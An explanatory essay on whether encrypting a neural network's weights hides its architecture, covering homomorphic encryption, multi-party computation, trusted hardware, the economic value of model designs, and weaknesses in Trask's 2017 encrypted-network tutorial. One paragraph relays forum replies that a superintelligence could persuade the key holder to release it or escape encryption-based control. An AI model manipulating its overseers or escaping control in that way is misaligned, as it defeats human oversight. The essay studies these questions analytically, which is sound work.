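# Does encrypting a neural network hide its architecture?

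## What a neural network consists of, and what it can mean to encrypt one

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of additions, multiplications and a few other simple steps. Its developers choose the steps and their order. During training, a computer sets the constants in those steps, called weights, by adjusting them repeatedly until the network's answers match known examples. Training a large network is expensive, and companies that pay for it usually want to keep the result to themselves. Several techniques now let a network run while its weights, or the data users feed into it, stay encrypted.

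A company needs to encrypt its neural network when it has to send the network to a machine it does not control. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes customers who insist on running a valuable model on their own infrastructure, sometimes in a cloud that must stay inside a country's borders. Once the weights have left the developer's data center, the developer has no technical means of enforcing the contract. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI workloads inside isolated hardware, released a standard for this situation, the Weight Custody Manifest. Under this standard, the weights stay encrypted until the customer's machine has proved that it meets conditions the developer signed. Google has the same problem with its Gemini models. Hecht announced in *NVIDIA Brings Agentic AI Reasoning to Enterprises With Google Cloud* that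 customers would be able to run Gemini on their own premises, on NVIDIA chips that protect both the users' prompts and the owner's model. Buck later reported in *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* that a preview had begun.

Even if a network's weights reach a machine encrypted and nobody breaks the encryption, the machine's owner may still be able to find out how many layers the network has, how wide they are, what each one computes and how they connect. How much of this is visible depends on the kind of encryption and on which party is looking.

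### Architecture, weights and training recipe

A very small network can illustrate the different things a company might want to hide. The beginner tutorial for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, uses one that identifies handwritten digits in grayscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. The network takes the 784 pixel values as input, computes 128 intermediate numbers, and outputs ten scores, one for each digit.

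A layer is one stage of this computation: it takes a list of numbers and hands a new list to the next layer. Both of the layers that do the work here are fully connected, which means that every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant, the bias. An activation function then changes each sum separately by a fixed nonlinear rule. The digit network uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. In the notation of Mann, Weinert and colleagues, in *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*, a survey of the field, a single unit computes

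z = f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x's are its inputs, the w's its weights, b its bias and f the activation function. Without f the two layers would collapse into one, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is again a weighted sum.

Each of the 128 hidden units has 784 weights and a bias, which makes 100,480 numbers. Each of the ten output units has 128 weights and a bias, which adds 1,290, for a total of 101,770. The Coatless Professor's *keras cheatsheet* lists the same total for these layers. "Weights" and "parameters" are both common names for all of these numbers, including the biases.

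The architecture is the number, type, size and connections of the layers. For the digit network, it fits into one sentence or four lines of code, whereas the weights take up about 407 kilobytes at four bytes each. This difference in size partly explains why people who talk about protecting a model tend to mean the weights. It also means that a very small leak can reveal the architecture.

The training recipe is the set of choices that produced the weights: the data, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights after each batch of examples), the schedule for how large the adjustments are, and the order of any training stages. TensorFlow's tutorial scales the pixels to values between 0 and 1, uses an optimizer called Adam, and goes through the training pictures five times. The finished network classifies 97.8% of unseen pictures correctly. The code also lists a "dropout" layer, but this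 belongs to the recipe because it blanks out a random fifth of the hidden values during training and does nothing afterwards. Someone who only watches the finished network run can't observe it.

Some parts of a network can be worked out from others. Suppose an encryption scheme turns each weight into one ciphertext, so the machine's owner can count 101,770 of them, and suppose the owner also knows that the network takes 784-pixel pictures and outputs ten scores. If the network has one fully connected hidden layer of h units, it has 795h + 10 weights, so h must be 128. The owner then knows the whole layout except the activation function, without having read any of the weights.

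The models behind chatbots combine the same ingredients on a far larger scale, in an arrangement called the Transformer. A Transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's hidden dimension. A stack of similar layers then transforms these vectors. Each layer combines fully connected layers with attention, a step that updates each token's vector using information from other tokens. A description of a Transformer's architecture must include at least the number of layers, the hidden dimension, the layout of the attention step and the activation function.

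### Trask's encrypted network

In March 2017 Andrew Trask, who blogs as iamtrask (2017), published a tutorial on encrypting a neural network. Earlier work that combined neural networks with encryption had mostly encrypted the data. Trask proposed keeping the network's weights encrypted throughout training and leaving the data readable. He said this would let a developer train a valuable network in an insecure place without risking the theft of its "intelligence". He added that the network's predictions would also be encrypted, so they could not affect the world until someone with the secret key chose to decrypt them. With superintelligent AI in mind, he suggested that the key holder could unlock either the whole network or one prediction at a time.

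The method rests on an encryption scheme that permits addition and multiplication of encrypted integers. Trask multiplies the weights by a large constant to make integers of them, and then encrypts them. His activation function is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, whose formula contains an exponential that the scheme cannot compute. He therefore substitutes the first terms of its Taylor series,

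σ(x) ≈ 1/2 + x/4 − x³/48 + x⁵/480,

which needs only sums and products and stays close to the true curve when x is small. In his demonstration a network with eight hidden units learns to tell favorable film reviews from unfavorable ones. It handles about two reviews per second, and after 1,042 reviews its running accuracy stands at 75.6%. Trask decrypted the predictions along the way in order to watch the progress, and he picked an encryption scheme for its simplicity, warning that it was possibly less secure than others. The demonstration therefore supports the claim that such training can work. It is weak evidence about how well the weights would withstand an attack.

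Trask also sketched a business use. A company trains a network, encrypts it and sends it to Party A, which trains it further on data it keeps private. The company then takes the network back, decrypts it, re-encrypts it under a new key and sends it to Party B. Trask wrote that the two parties could not know they had received the same network. This is plausible for the encrypted numbers, but his code leaves the layer sizes visible, and two parties who compared their copies would find the same layout.

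Some readers on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, doubted the promise about superintelligence in Trask's tutorial, *Building Safe A.I*. One replied that a superintelligence could probably persuade the holder of the key to release it, or escape less directly. Another pointed out that the worry about advanced AI is that it will pursue the wrong goals, and making its outputs unreadable doesn't correct those goals. A third thought the scheme could still help keep bad actors from altering an AI before it becomes powerful. These objections have some force against encryption as a means of control. They don't affect the promise about theft, which is easier to examine because one can ask exactly what a thief would fail to get.

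### Five uses of encryption

Trask's scheme is an example of homomorphic encryption, which lets a party without the key add and multiply encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result. Ronald Rivest, Leonard Adleman and Michael Dertouzos proposed the idea in the late 1970s, and Craig Gentry found the first scheme that allowed unlimited additions and multiplications in 2009. Mann and colleagues explain that ciphertexts in current schemes contain a little random noise. Every operation adds to the noise, and if it grows too large the result decrypts wrongly, so a long computation needs periodic bootstrapping, a computationally heavy step that refreshes the ciphertext. *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi, 2026) names CKKS as the main scheme for machine learning. CKKS packs many numbers into one ciphertext and can add them, multiply them or rotate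 them, which means shifting their positions. Anyone who runs a network this way first has to write it as a circuit, a fixed list of these operations.

Running a neural network on encrypted data used to take too much computation for all but very small networks. CryptoNets, an early system, needed 250 seconds to run a small digit-reading network, according to *PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026). On November 30, 2026, the company Belfort released Bel-0, which runs Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available language model with eight billion weights, on encrypted prompts. It produces about two tokens per second on eight NVIDIA B200 processors (De Poorter, 2026, *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer*). That is much slower than the same model without encryption, but fast enough to summarize a document.

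In secure multi-party computation, several parties compute a joint result by exchanging messages, without showing one another their inputs. One common method is secret sharing. To share the number 7, its owner might give 19 to one party and −12 to another (real protocols draw the shares at random from a fixed range, so that neither share alone reveals anything about the number). If both parties multiply their shares by 3, they hold 57 and −36, which add up to 21. Multiplying two secret numbers together is harder and requires the parties to communicate. OpenMined, an open-source project to which Trask's tutorial directs its readers, later moved toward this approach. In *Encrypted Training with PyTorch + PySyft*, theoryffel trained a network on encrypted values by multi-party computation and reported good results on handwritten digits. In the textbook definition of multi-party computation,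 which Mann and colleagues repeat, the inputs are secret and the function is public. When the function is a neural network, the weights count as the owner's secret input, while the architecture is part of the public function.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Application of Cryptographic Primitives in AI Accelerators* (Ganji, 2025) describes using such proofs in AI to let a verifier confirm that a computation ran correctly. The model owner can run the network on its own machine, with the weights in readable form, and attach a proof that the answer came from the network it had committed to. The secrecy concerns what the verifier can learn from the proof.

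A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a hardware-protected region of a processor whose memory is encrypted and closed to the machine's operator. Inside it, the network runs on readable weights at close to normal speed. Before the owner hands over the decryption key, the region has to be identified by attestation. In OPAQUE's standard, the software that needs the weights requests a single-use challenge from a key broker. The processor signs a statement that ties this challenge to a fingerprint of the running software and to a key for the transfer. The broker checks the signatures and the fingerprint, then seals the decryption key so that only this software can open it. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from the genuine chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's signing key. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique concedes in the Agentic AI Foundation's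 *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that a matching fingerprint shows which software is running, but approved software that can export the weights can still do so after attestation.

Companies routinely encrypt files on disk and traffic on the network. This is the most familiar protection but the weakest for hiding an architecture, because it ends when a machine loads the data to work on it. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, notes that users' prompts are readable in memory while a model processes them. The same is true of the model itself, because an ordinary processor can't compute with weights that are still encrypted. An operator with access to the memory can therefore read both the weights and the architecture.

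### Hidden from whom

In an encrypted deployment, a network runs while its weights, its inputs or both stay encrypted against some party. Every such deployment has three roles. The model owner trained the network and wants to keep it secret. The evaluator, whom the others may have no reason to trust, runs the network on its own machine. The user supplies the input and usually reads the answer. One company can fill two of these roles, which changes whom the architecture must be hidden from.

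| Arrangement | Evaluator | Who has readable weights | Who reads the answer | Party that might learn the architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file, ordinary machine | Customer or cloud company | The evaluator, after loading | The user | The evaluator |
| Homomorphic encryption of the input | Model owner | Model owner | The user, who holds the key | The user |
| Homomorphic encryption of the weights | Customer or cloud company | Model owner | Model owner, who holds the key and may pass the answer on | The evaluator |
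| Secure multi-party computation | Model owner and user jointly | Model owner | The user | The user |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Model owner | Model owner | The user, who also checks the proof | The user |
| Trusted execution environment | Customer or cloud company | Only the software inside the protected region | The user | The evaluator |

Homomorphic encryption appears twice because the phrase "encrypted neural network" covers two opposite arrangements. The usual one protects the user. In *FHEON* (2025), a framework for building such networks, the server holds the weights in readable form, computes on the client's encrypted input and returns a result that only the client can decrypt. The server belongs to the model owner, so the architecture could only be kept secret from the client. Some systems do not attempt this. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (2026), which describes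 a way to run the language model Llama 3 8B under encryption, treats both the architecture and the weights as public and protects only the prompt. The same is in effect true of Bel-0, since anyone can download the model it runs.

Ren and colleagues reverse the arrangement, as Trask had done. In PrivDNN the owner encrypts the most important units of an image-recognition network and sends the whole network to the client, who runs it on private pictures. The client masks the encrypted units' outputs with a random factor and returns them to the owner for decryption. Ren and colleagues say this encryption preserves the model's privacy "perfectly", yet the first assumption they list is that the client knows the architecture. The two statements are compatible only because Ren and colleagues define model privacy as the client's inability to copy or use the network without permission, and knowing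 the architecture does not by itself violate that definition.

A deployment can also hide the architecture from one party and show it to another. *PRICE* (2026), a system for classifying images, keeps most of the network on a server near the user. That server also encrypts the intermediate results and decrypts the answers. A distant cloud server stores only the last layer, in encrypted form. The cloud's operator knows that this layer multiplies a matrix by a vector and adds a bias, but has no copy of the earlier layers. Whoever runs the nearby server can inspect all of those earlier layers.

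Mann and colleagues list the secrecy of the architecture as a separate goal from the secrecy of the input, the result and the weights. Practically every system in their survey aims to protect those three, but only some aim to hide the architecture. *EncFormer* (2026), a recent two-party protocol for Transformers, follows the common practice and assumes that both sides know the architecture. This simplifies the cryptography, and the owner loses little if the design is public anyway or worth nothing without the weights. Ren and colleagues add the assumption that the client does not have the owner's training data, because a client who had it "could train her model from scratch".

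## How much of a model's value lies in its design

A model owner who encrypts the weights but leaves the architecture visible assumes that the architecture is worth little on its own. Arguments against this assumption usually start with the enormous improvement in language models since the early 2010s, which came partly from better designs as well as from more chips. If designs matter that much, a competitor who learned a good one could train a strong model without seeing the original weights. Several research groups have tried to measure how much better methods contributed. Their results support the historical claim fairly well, but provide much less evidence about the value of the designs that companies keep secret today.

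### Progress measured in computing power

Researchers compare different kinds of improvements by how much training compute each one saves, measured in arithmetic operations called FLOPs (floating-point operations). An improvement's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance. For example, if a new activation function cuts the time needed to reach a given result from 100 days to 50 on the same chips, its gain is 2.

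Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that later work set out to explain. They gathered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with scores for how well each predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They began with a known formula for the loss, a measure of prediction error that falls as a model improves:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ,

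where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and the other symbols are constants. They then let every parameter and every token count for more with each passing year, so that a network from 2020 could behave like a larger network from 2015. The rate that best fitted the data gave the pace of progress. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

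At this pace, the gain from 2014 to 2023 would be 22,000-fold. Later papers often quote the figure for 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive because no two models in their data differed by even a factor of 10,000. Over the same years, the compute developers used grew about a million-fold, so even on this estimate, better methods contributed less than more compute.

The factor of 22,000 covers optimizers and every other change in method as well as architecture, and Ho and colleagues could not separate better algorithms from better training data. They estimated the gain from the Transformer alone at a factor of 7.2, with a confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Because gains multiply, the natural way to calculate the Transformer's share of the total is to compare logarithms. Log 7.2 divided by log 22,000 is about 0.2, so the Transformer accounts for about a fifth of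 the progress.

### From the LSTM to the Transformer

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which inventions account for the compute saved by better methods. They ran ablations on a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they replaced one component with an alternative, usually an older one, retrained the network and measured how the compute needed to reach the same loss changed.

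| Change | Kind of choice | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the token vectors before each block of computation instead of after it | Architecture | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimizer instead of stochastic gradient descent | Training recipe | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word order | Architecture | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function instead of GeLU | Architecture | 1.17 |
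| RMSNorm, a simpler rescaling formula, instead of LayerNorm | Architecture | 1.09 |
| One common learning-rate schedule instead of another | Training recipe | Under 1.05 |

None of these gains reaches a factor of 2, and together they yield less than their product. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" Transformer by undoing four later changes at once: the activation function, the rescaling, the encoding of word order and the learning-rate schedule. Based on the product of the separate gains, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient, but they measured 1.33. When they compared the modern Transformer with a network from before 2017, the product was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. They offer the analogy that a Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping one part at a time exaggerates what each part contributes. By the same reasoning,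 a single stolen detail may be worth less to a competitor than an ablation in its original network suggests.

The network from before 2017 was an LSTM (long short-term memory), then a leading design for language. An LSTM reads a text one token at a time and updates a running memory, whereas attention gives a Transformer direct access to all the earlier tokens. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. In both families the loss fell toward a floor of 1.9 along a power law,

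L − 1.9 = A/Cᵅ,

where C is the training compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A larger exponent means that extra compute brings a larger improvement, so the two curves draw apart as budgets grow. The 7.9-fold gap at the loss used for the ablations widened to 29-fold at a more demanding one. With these exponents the Transformer's advantage roughly doubles whenever compute grows tenfold. The retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern one's, which suggests that the later refinements don't become much more valuable at scale.

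Gundlach and colleagues then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for a 2023 training budget, and reconstructed a total gain of 3,360 at that scale. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, or about 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Another factor of 3.7 comes from the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule for dividing a budget between a larger network and more data. The remaining factor of 2.6 includes mixture-of-experts layers, for which they took a gain of 2 from earlier studies. In these layers, a small router sends each token to a few of many alternative subnetworks, so most of the parameters are unused at any moment. The total is still smaller than 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5.

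These numbers come from extrapolating about five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested what happens if the difference between the two exponents is off by a quarter. If the curves are still required to match the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860. Without that requirement, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. Ho, writing about an earlier version of the paper in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, called the extrapolation heroic and asked for the same experiment at larger scales. Better tuning might improve the LSTMs, which few people have tried to scale up. But all the networks trained on stretches of only 128 tokens, and longer texts may favor the Transformer. The factor of 352 is therefore uncertain, but the broader finding is firmer because the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule together made up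 most of the gain in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

The claim that architecture drove much of past progress has decent support, but that support depends heavily on one change, the transformer. Researchers at Google published it in 2017, and anyone can use it. A secret architecture today would need to contain another advance of similar size to be worth as much.

### Improvements since 2017

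The value of a design to a thief depends on what the thief already has. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers appears to become 63% more efficient per year when compared with LSTMs, but has a constant twofold efficiency gain when compared with ordinary Transformers. A company that might steal an architecture in 2026 already builds Transformers, so the comparison with ordinary Transformers is the relevant one.

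Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, come closer to this comparison because they start from GPT-2, a Transformer from 2019. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published way of building and training a model and one public collection of training text. They then trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. With a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the newest text gave a gain of 12.0 over the oldest. The newest way of building and training a model, which includes the optimizer and learning-rate schedule as well as the architecture, gave a gain of 3.7. The two gains were largely independent, so at this scale a competitor with different data would still get most of the benefit of a stolen design.

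Factors of this size are small next to 22,000, but they can be worth a lot of money. Suppose a company spends $100 million on compute for a training run. If its secret design has a gain of 1.33, a competitor without it would have to spend $133 million to match the result.

Measuring compute savings also leaves out part of a design's value. Patel and Han argue that model research since 2019 has contributed mainly by making large amounts of compute usable. As networks and chip clusters grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and many architectural changes exist to prevent that. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives the example of long inputs, where the original attention step needed so much memory that the chips did almost no useful work. A variant from 2019 cut the memory but made the model worse, and later variants recovered most of the lost quality.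 These effects would hardly show up in an experiment on short texts.

A current secret could also be valuable because large-scale tests are expensive. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an improvement that grows with scale may look unimpressive in a small test. A company therefore has to spend heavily before it knows whether the idea works. Someone who learned that a leading developer had adopted a particular design would get the result without paying for the test. This argument is plausible, but no public evidence shows that any company now holds a secret comparable to the Transformer.

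### Differences between companies

If secret designs were worth a lot, the companies that have them should get better models out of the same compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) looks for this advantage in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It fits an equation that predicts each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from its training compute, its release period and the company that made it. It attributes any variation these three factors don't explain to the individual model.

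At the frontier, compute explains 80–90% of performance. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model at the end of the period, used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best at the beginning. On the scale that Mertens and colleagues use, the extra compute alone would have produced a larger improvement than the actual one between the two models.

Across all 809 models, the company that developed a model explains 14–18% of the differences in performance. Mertens and colleagues express a company's advantage as the increase in compute that would bring the same improvement. Microsoft's advantage over small developers is 1.407, and a tenfold increase in compute brings an improvement of 0.789, so the advantage equals about 1.8 tenfold increases. Microsoft's models therefore performed as if they had used roughly 60 times (10^1.8) their actual compute. For DeepSeek, a Chinese developer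 known for its efficient designs, the factor is only 2.3.

These factors do not isolate the value of architecture. Mertens and colleagues list fine-tuning strategies, high-quality datasets, teacher models and engineering skill among the possible sources of a company's advantage. A teacher model is a larger network whose outputs are used to train a smaller one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. The same article cites Microsoft's Phi models as a case where synthetic data saved compute. Such advantages come from how a model is trained, so knowing its architecture would not be enough to reproduce them.

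Models from the same company also differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. After accounting for compute, release period and company, models at the 90th percentile still used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Mertens and colleagues suggest experimentation, specialization and fine-tuning as reasons. A company-wide secret can't explain this spread, because all the company's models would benefit from it.

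The study is weakest for the models where secrecy matters most. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI don't publish the size of their leading models, so Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates, and the effects they found for these three companies are not statistically significant. The general pattern held when they dropped the models with estimated sizes, but this also removed large proprietary models from the data. The equation also can't isolate architecture, because a design that everyone copies raises the shared trend and a design used only once falls into the unexplained remainder. The 14–18% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what architecture contributes.

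Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. For these, the training recipe may matter even more. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and 18 months of gains came from further training alone. Further training changes the weights but normally not the layers. If this is right, someone who copied the architecture at the start of those 18 months would have gained none of the later progress. OpenAI has not published the designs that would confirm or refute this.

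### What a thief can do with a design

In July 2026, the American policy research organization RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues), a study of how AI companies could protect their know-how. It defines algorithmic insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. These include architectures, training methods, ways of cleaning data and tricks for running a finished model cheaply, but not the weights or the raw data.

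Someone who steals a leading model's weights can run and adapt the model immediately, without doing any research of their own. A stolen insight provides nothing to run, but it can improve every model the thief trains from then on. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. An adversary who had stolen this method before its publication could have made each of their own later models much more useful.

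A thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to benefit from a stolen design. In an encrypted deployment, the evaluator is often a bank, a hospital or a cloud company's customer, and few of these could train a competitive language model even with the complete design. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief without the necessary resources might sell an insight to someone who has them.

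Such a buyer mainly saves the cost of the search. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of its V3 model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that this sum excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. They cite analysts who put the company's total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. DeepSeek used those servers for much besides testing designs, so the larger figure is not an estimate of the cost of finding the V3 architecture. Still, the gap shows that the cost of a final run can greatly understate the work behind it.

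To support their case for protecting insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues' finding that compute requirements halve every eight months. That rate suits a category as broad as insights, which includes know-how about data. It overstates the gains from architecture alone, by an amount that nobody has measured well.

The location of a company's insights matters for encryption. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its insights are spread across source code, design documents, chat messages and the memories of its staff. In one hypothetical scenario, a researcher asks a colleague about a training recipe, and the colleague pastes all of it into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. The researcher then downloads it to a laptop. The most valuable ideas are often the easiest to pass on. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that something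 like the Transformer's attention step could leak through an overheard phone call. Experts RAND consulted rated spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

Encrypting a deployment does not block any of these routes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartmentalization, in which each employee sees only the know-how their job requires. The lowest levels rely on habit and good management, while the highest involve separate shielded buildings, a ban on remote work and limits on travel. A company that lets hundreds of engineers read its architecture files gains little by hiding the layer count from a customer, unless it trusts the engineers much more than the customer.

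A developer may well trust its staff more than an outside evaluator, since staff are bound by contracts and work under its supervision, while the evaluator can use the running network for as long as it likes. Deploying a model can also expose its design without any leak from the staff. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, and that outsiders may partly infer an architecture from a model's outputs and response times. Researchers have recovered the hidden dimension of a commercial model from its answers.

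### Published and withheld architectures

A developer who releases a model's weights has to release the architecture too, because nobody can run the weights without knowing which layers they belong to. Many developers now release both for large models. Sebastian Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes ten new architectures from January and February 2026. His *LLM Architecture Gallery* collects such designs and lets readers compare any two side by side. The newest entry, GLM-5.4, is unusual because the data passes through layers 27 to 54 twice before moving on to the last 24.

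Developers often publish their models' designs in detail. On July 27, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, with a technical report. According to 凤凰网科技's *Kimi K3正式开源* (2026), a Chinese news article, the report describes the attention layers, the training methods and the mixture-of-experts design, which uses 16 of 896 experts for each token. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra combines 48 mixture-of-experts layers, 48 Mamba-2 layers and 12 attention layers, as Raschka reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra Latent MoE*. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), on a 400-billion-parameter model from a small American company, describes the design decisions and the reasons for them. The company had limited time and compute, so it chose an architecture that would train stably.

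Some developers publish a design before the main product that will use it. In August 2026 Alibaba released a model built on the architecture of its upcoming Qwen4 series (Constantin, 2026, *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B*). In late October the French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter model, Large 4. Three weeks of extra training had raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defense (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

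All this publishing lowers the value of a secret architecture, because a thief could instead use a recent, well-documented design for free. Good designs still have value, and other companies copy them. Raschka (2026), in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week*, describes Solar Open 2, a model from Upstage that uses three of Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention layers for every more conventional layer. Upstage evidently found Moonshot's layer useful in a network with its own weights. Moonshot says that this layer and other techniques made scaling up its models about 2.5 times as efficient. The company's figure includes the gain from a software library for communication between chips, so the architecture's share must be smaller.

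Moonshot had a commercial reason to give K3 away. Demand for the model exceeded the company's computing capacity within days of launch. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that releasing the weights lets other organizations run the model on their own machines, which could spread it much further than Moonshot could alone. The leading American developers, by contrast, keep the weights of their strongest systems private.

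They usually keep the architecture private as well. In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the architecture, including the model's size, along with the hardware, training compute, data and training method, citing competition and safety. A year later, Ho and colleagues could cite only a rumor that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model. The refusal shows that OpenAI saw some advantage in secrecy, but it is weak evidence about architecture in particular, because a company loses little by staying silent and OpenAI withheld almost everything at once.

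How much an owner gains by hiding a model's architecture depends largely on where the design came from. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model and encrypts the result has no architecture to protect, because its only secrets are the new weights and the recipe that produced them. But Google has not published the full design of Gemini, so when it places the model on a customer's premises, it risks losing whatever that design adds to the best published ones. Outsiders can't measure that addition while the design stays secret. Judging by published models, it could be a ratio of three layers of one type to one of another, a block of 28 layers that runs twice, or attention in only 12 of 108 layers. An evaluator who can count a network's layers and tell their types apart would learn any of these.

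## Homomorphic encryption and the party that runs the network

When a model owner encrypts a network's weights and gives the network to another party to run, that party can count the layers and tell their types apart because it carries out every step itself. If the owner runs the network on data the user has encrypted, the architecture stays on the owner's machine and only indirect traces of it reach the user. If a rented cloud server runs the network for both the owner and the user, the server's operator can learn as much about the architecture as the outside party in the first case, even if the weights and the data are both encrypted.

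### What the evaluator needs in order to compute

A homomorphic encryption scheme has four parts, which *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) defines formally. Key generation creates a public key pk and a secret key. Encryption turns a message into a ciphertext, and decryption uses the secret key to recover the message. The fourth part, evaluation, does the computing. If w stands for the weights and x for an input that the evaluator can read, then

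Eval(pk, C, Enc(w), x) = Enc(C(w, x)).

C is the circuit, the list of additions and multiplications that make up the network. A number has many possible encryptions, so the equals sign means only that both sides decrypt to the same answer.

For example, suppose the owner of a single unit with two weights, 3 and −2, encrypts both and sends them to the evaluator, which wants to apply the unit to the inputs 5 and 4. The evaluator multiplies the first ciphertext by 5 and the second by 4, then adds the results. This gives it an encryption of 7, which only the owner can decrypt. The evaluator has learned neither the weights nor the answer, but it knows that the unit has two inputs and computes a weighted sum, because it could not have done the calculation otherwise.

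The standard security requirement, IND-CPA, is defined by a game in which an attacker with the public key chooses two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one, and guesses which it was. The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than chance. This protects the values of the weights very well. It doesn't protect the number of weights, because the two messages have the same length. It also doesn't protect the circuit, which isn't part of the game. An evaluator can therefore read off the architecture without breaking the encryption. *Maliciously Circuit-Private FHE from Information-Theoretic Principles* (2022) likewise states that IND-CPA security keeps the encrypted data private but guarantees no privacy for the computation.

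### Trask's program

Trask's film-review classifier is a convenient test case because he published the program on his blog, iamtrask. He encrypted the weights, but anyone who runs the program can read the line that sets the number of hidden units to 8 and the learning rate to 0.1. The network has one input for each word in its vocabulary, hidden units with no activation function, and a single output. The output goes through the polynomial that replaces the sigmoid, and anyone familiar with Taylor series can recognize the polynomial by its coefficients. The training loop adjusts the weights by plain gradient descent after every review.

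Trask could have hidden some of this. The learning rate is a number the program multiplies by, so he could have encrypted it along with the weights. He could also have encrypted the polynomial's coefficients. The evaluator would then have seen a polynomial of degree five without knowing which function it replaced. The number of hidden units is harder to hide because it determines how many operations the evaluator performs. An owner can disguise it with dummy units or with a universal circuit, which can evaluate any network up to a certain size, but both add work to an already slow computation.

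An evaluator with this program could get nearly the same weights without attacking the encryption. The reviews are readable, and a fixed random seed, 1234, determines the starting weights, so the evaluator could train the same network without encryption. A company that trained its network privately before encrypting it would avoid this problem, but its layer sizes would still be exposed.

The encryption was weak too. In Trask's introductory routine, the secret part of the key is a column of digits from 0 to 9. To decrypt the first number in an encrypted list, the key holder multiplies the list's last entry by the first secret digit, adds the first entry, and divides by a public constant. An attacker can try all ten digits and narrow each encrypted number to ten possible values.

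That is a fault of the example code, but the underlying scheme also had problems. Zhou and Wornell proposed it in *Efficient Homomorphic Encryption on Integer Vectors and Its Applications* as a faster alternative to general homomorphic encryption. In 2016, the year before Trask's tutorial appeared, Bogos, Gaspoz and Vaudenay described three attacks on it in *Cryptanalysis of a Homomorphic Encryption Scheme*.

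One attack exploits the lack of fresh randomness in the encryption step. If a sender encrypts the same message under enough different public keys, an eavesdropper can combine the ciphertexts into a system of linear equations and solve it for the message. Trask's plan to send a network to several companies under different keys is close to this situation. If enough customers received the same version, anyone who collected their copies could compute the weights.

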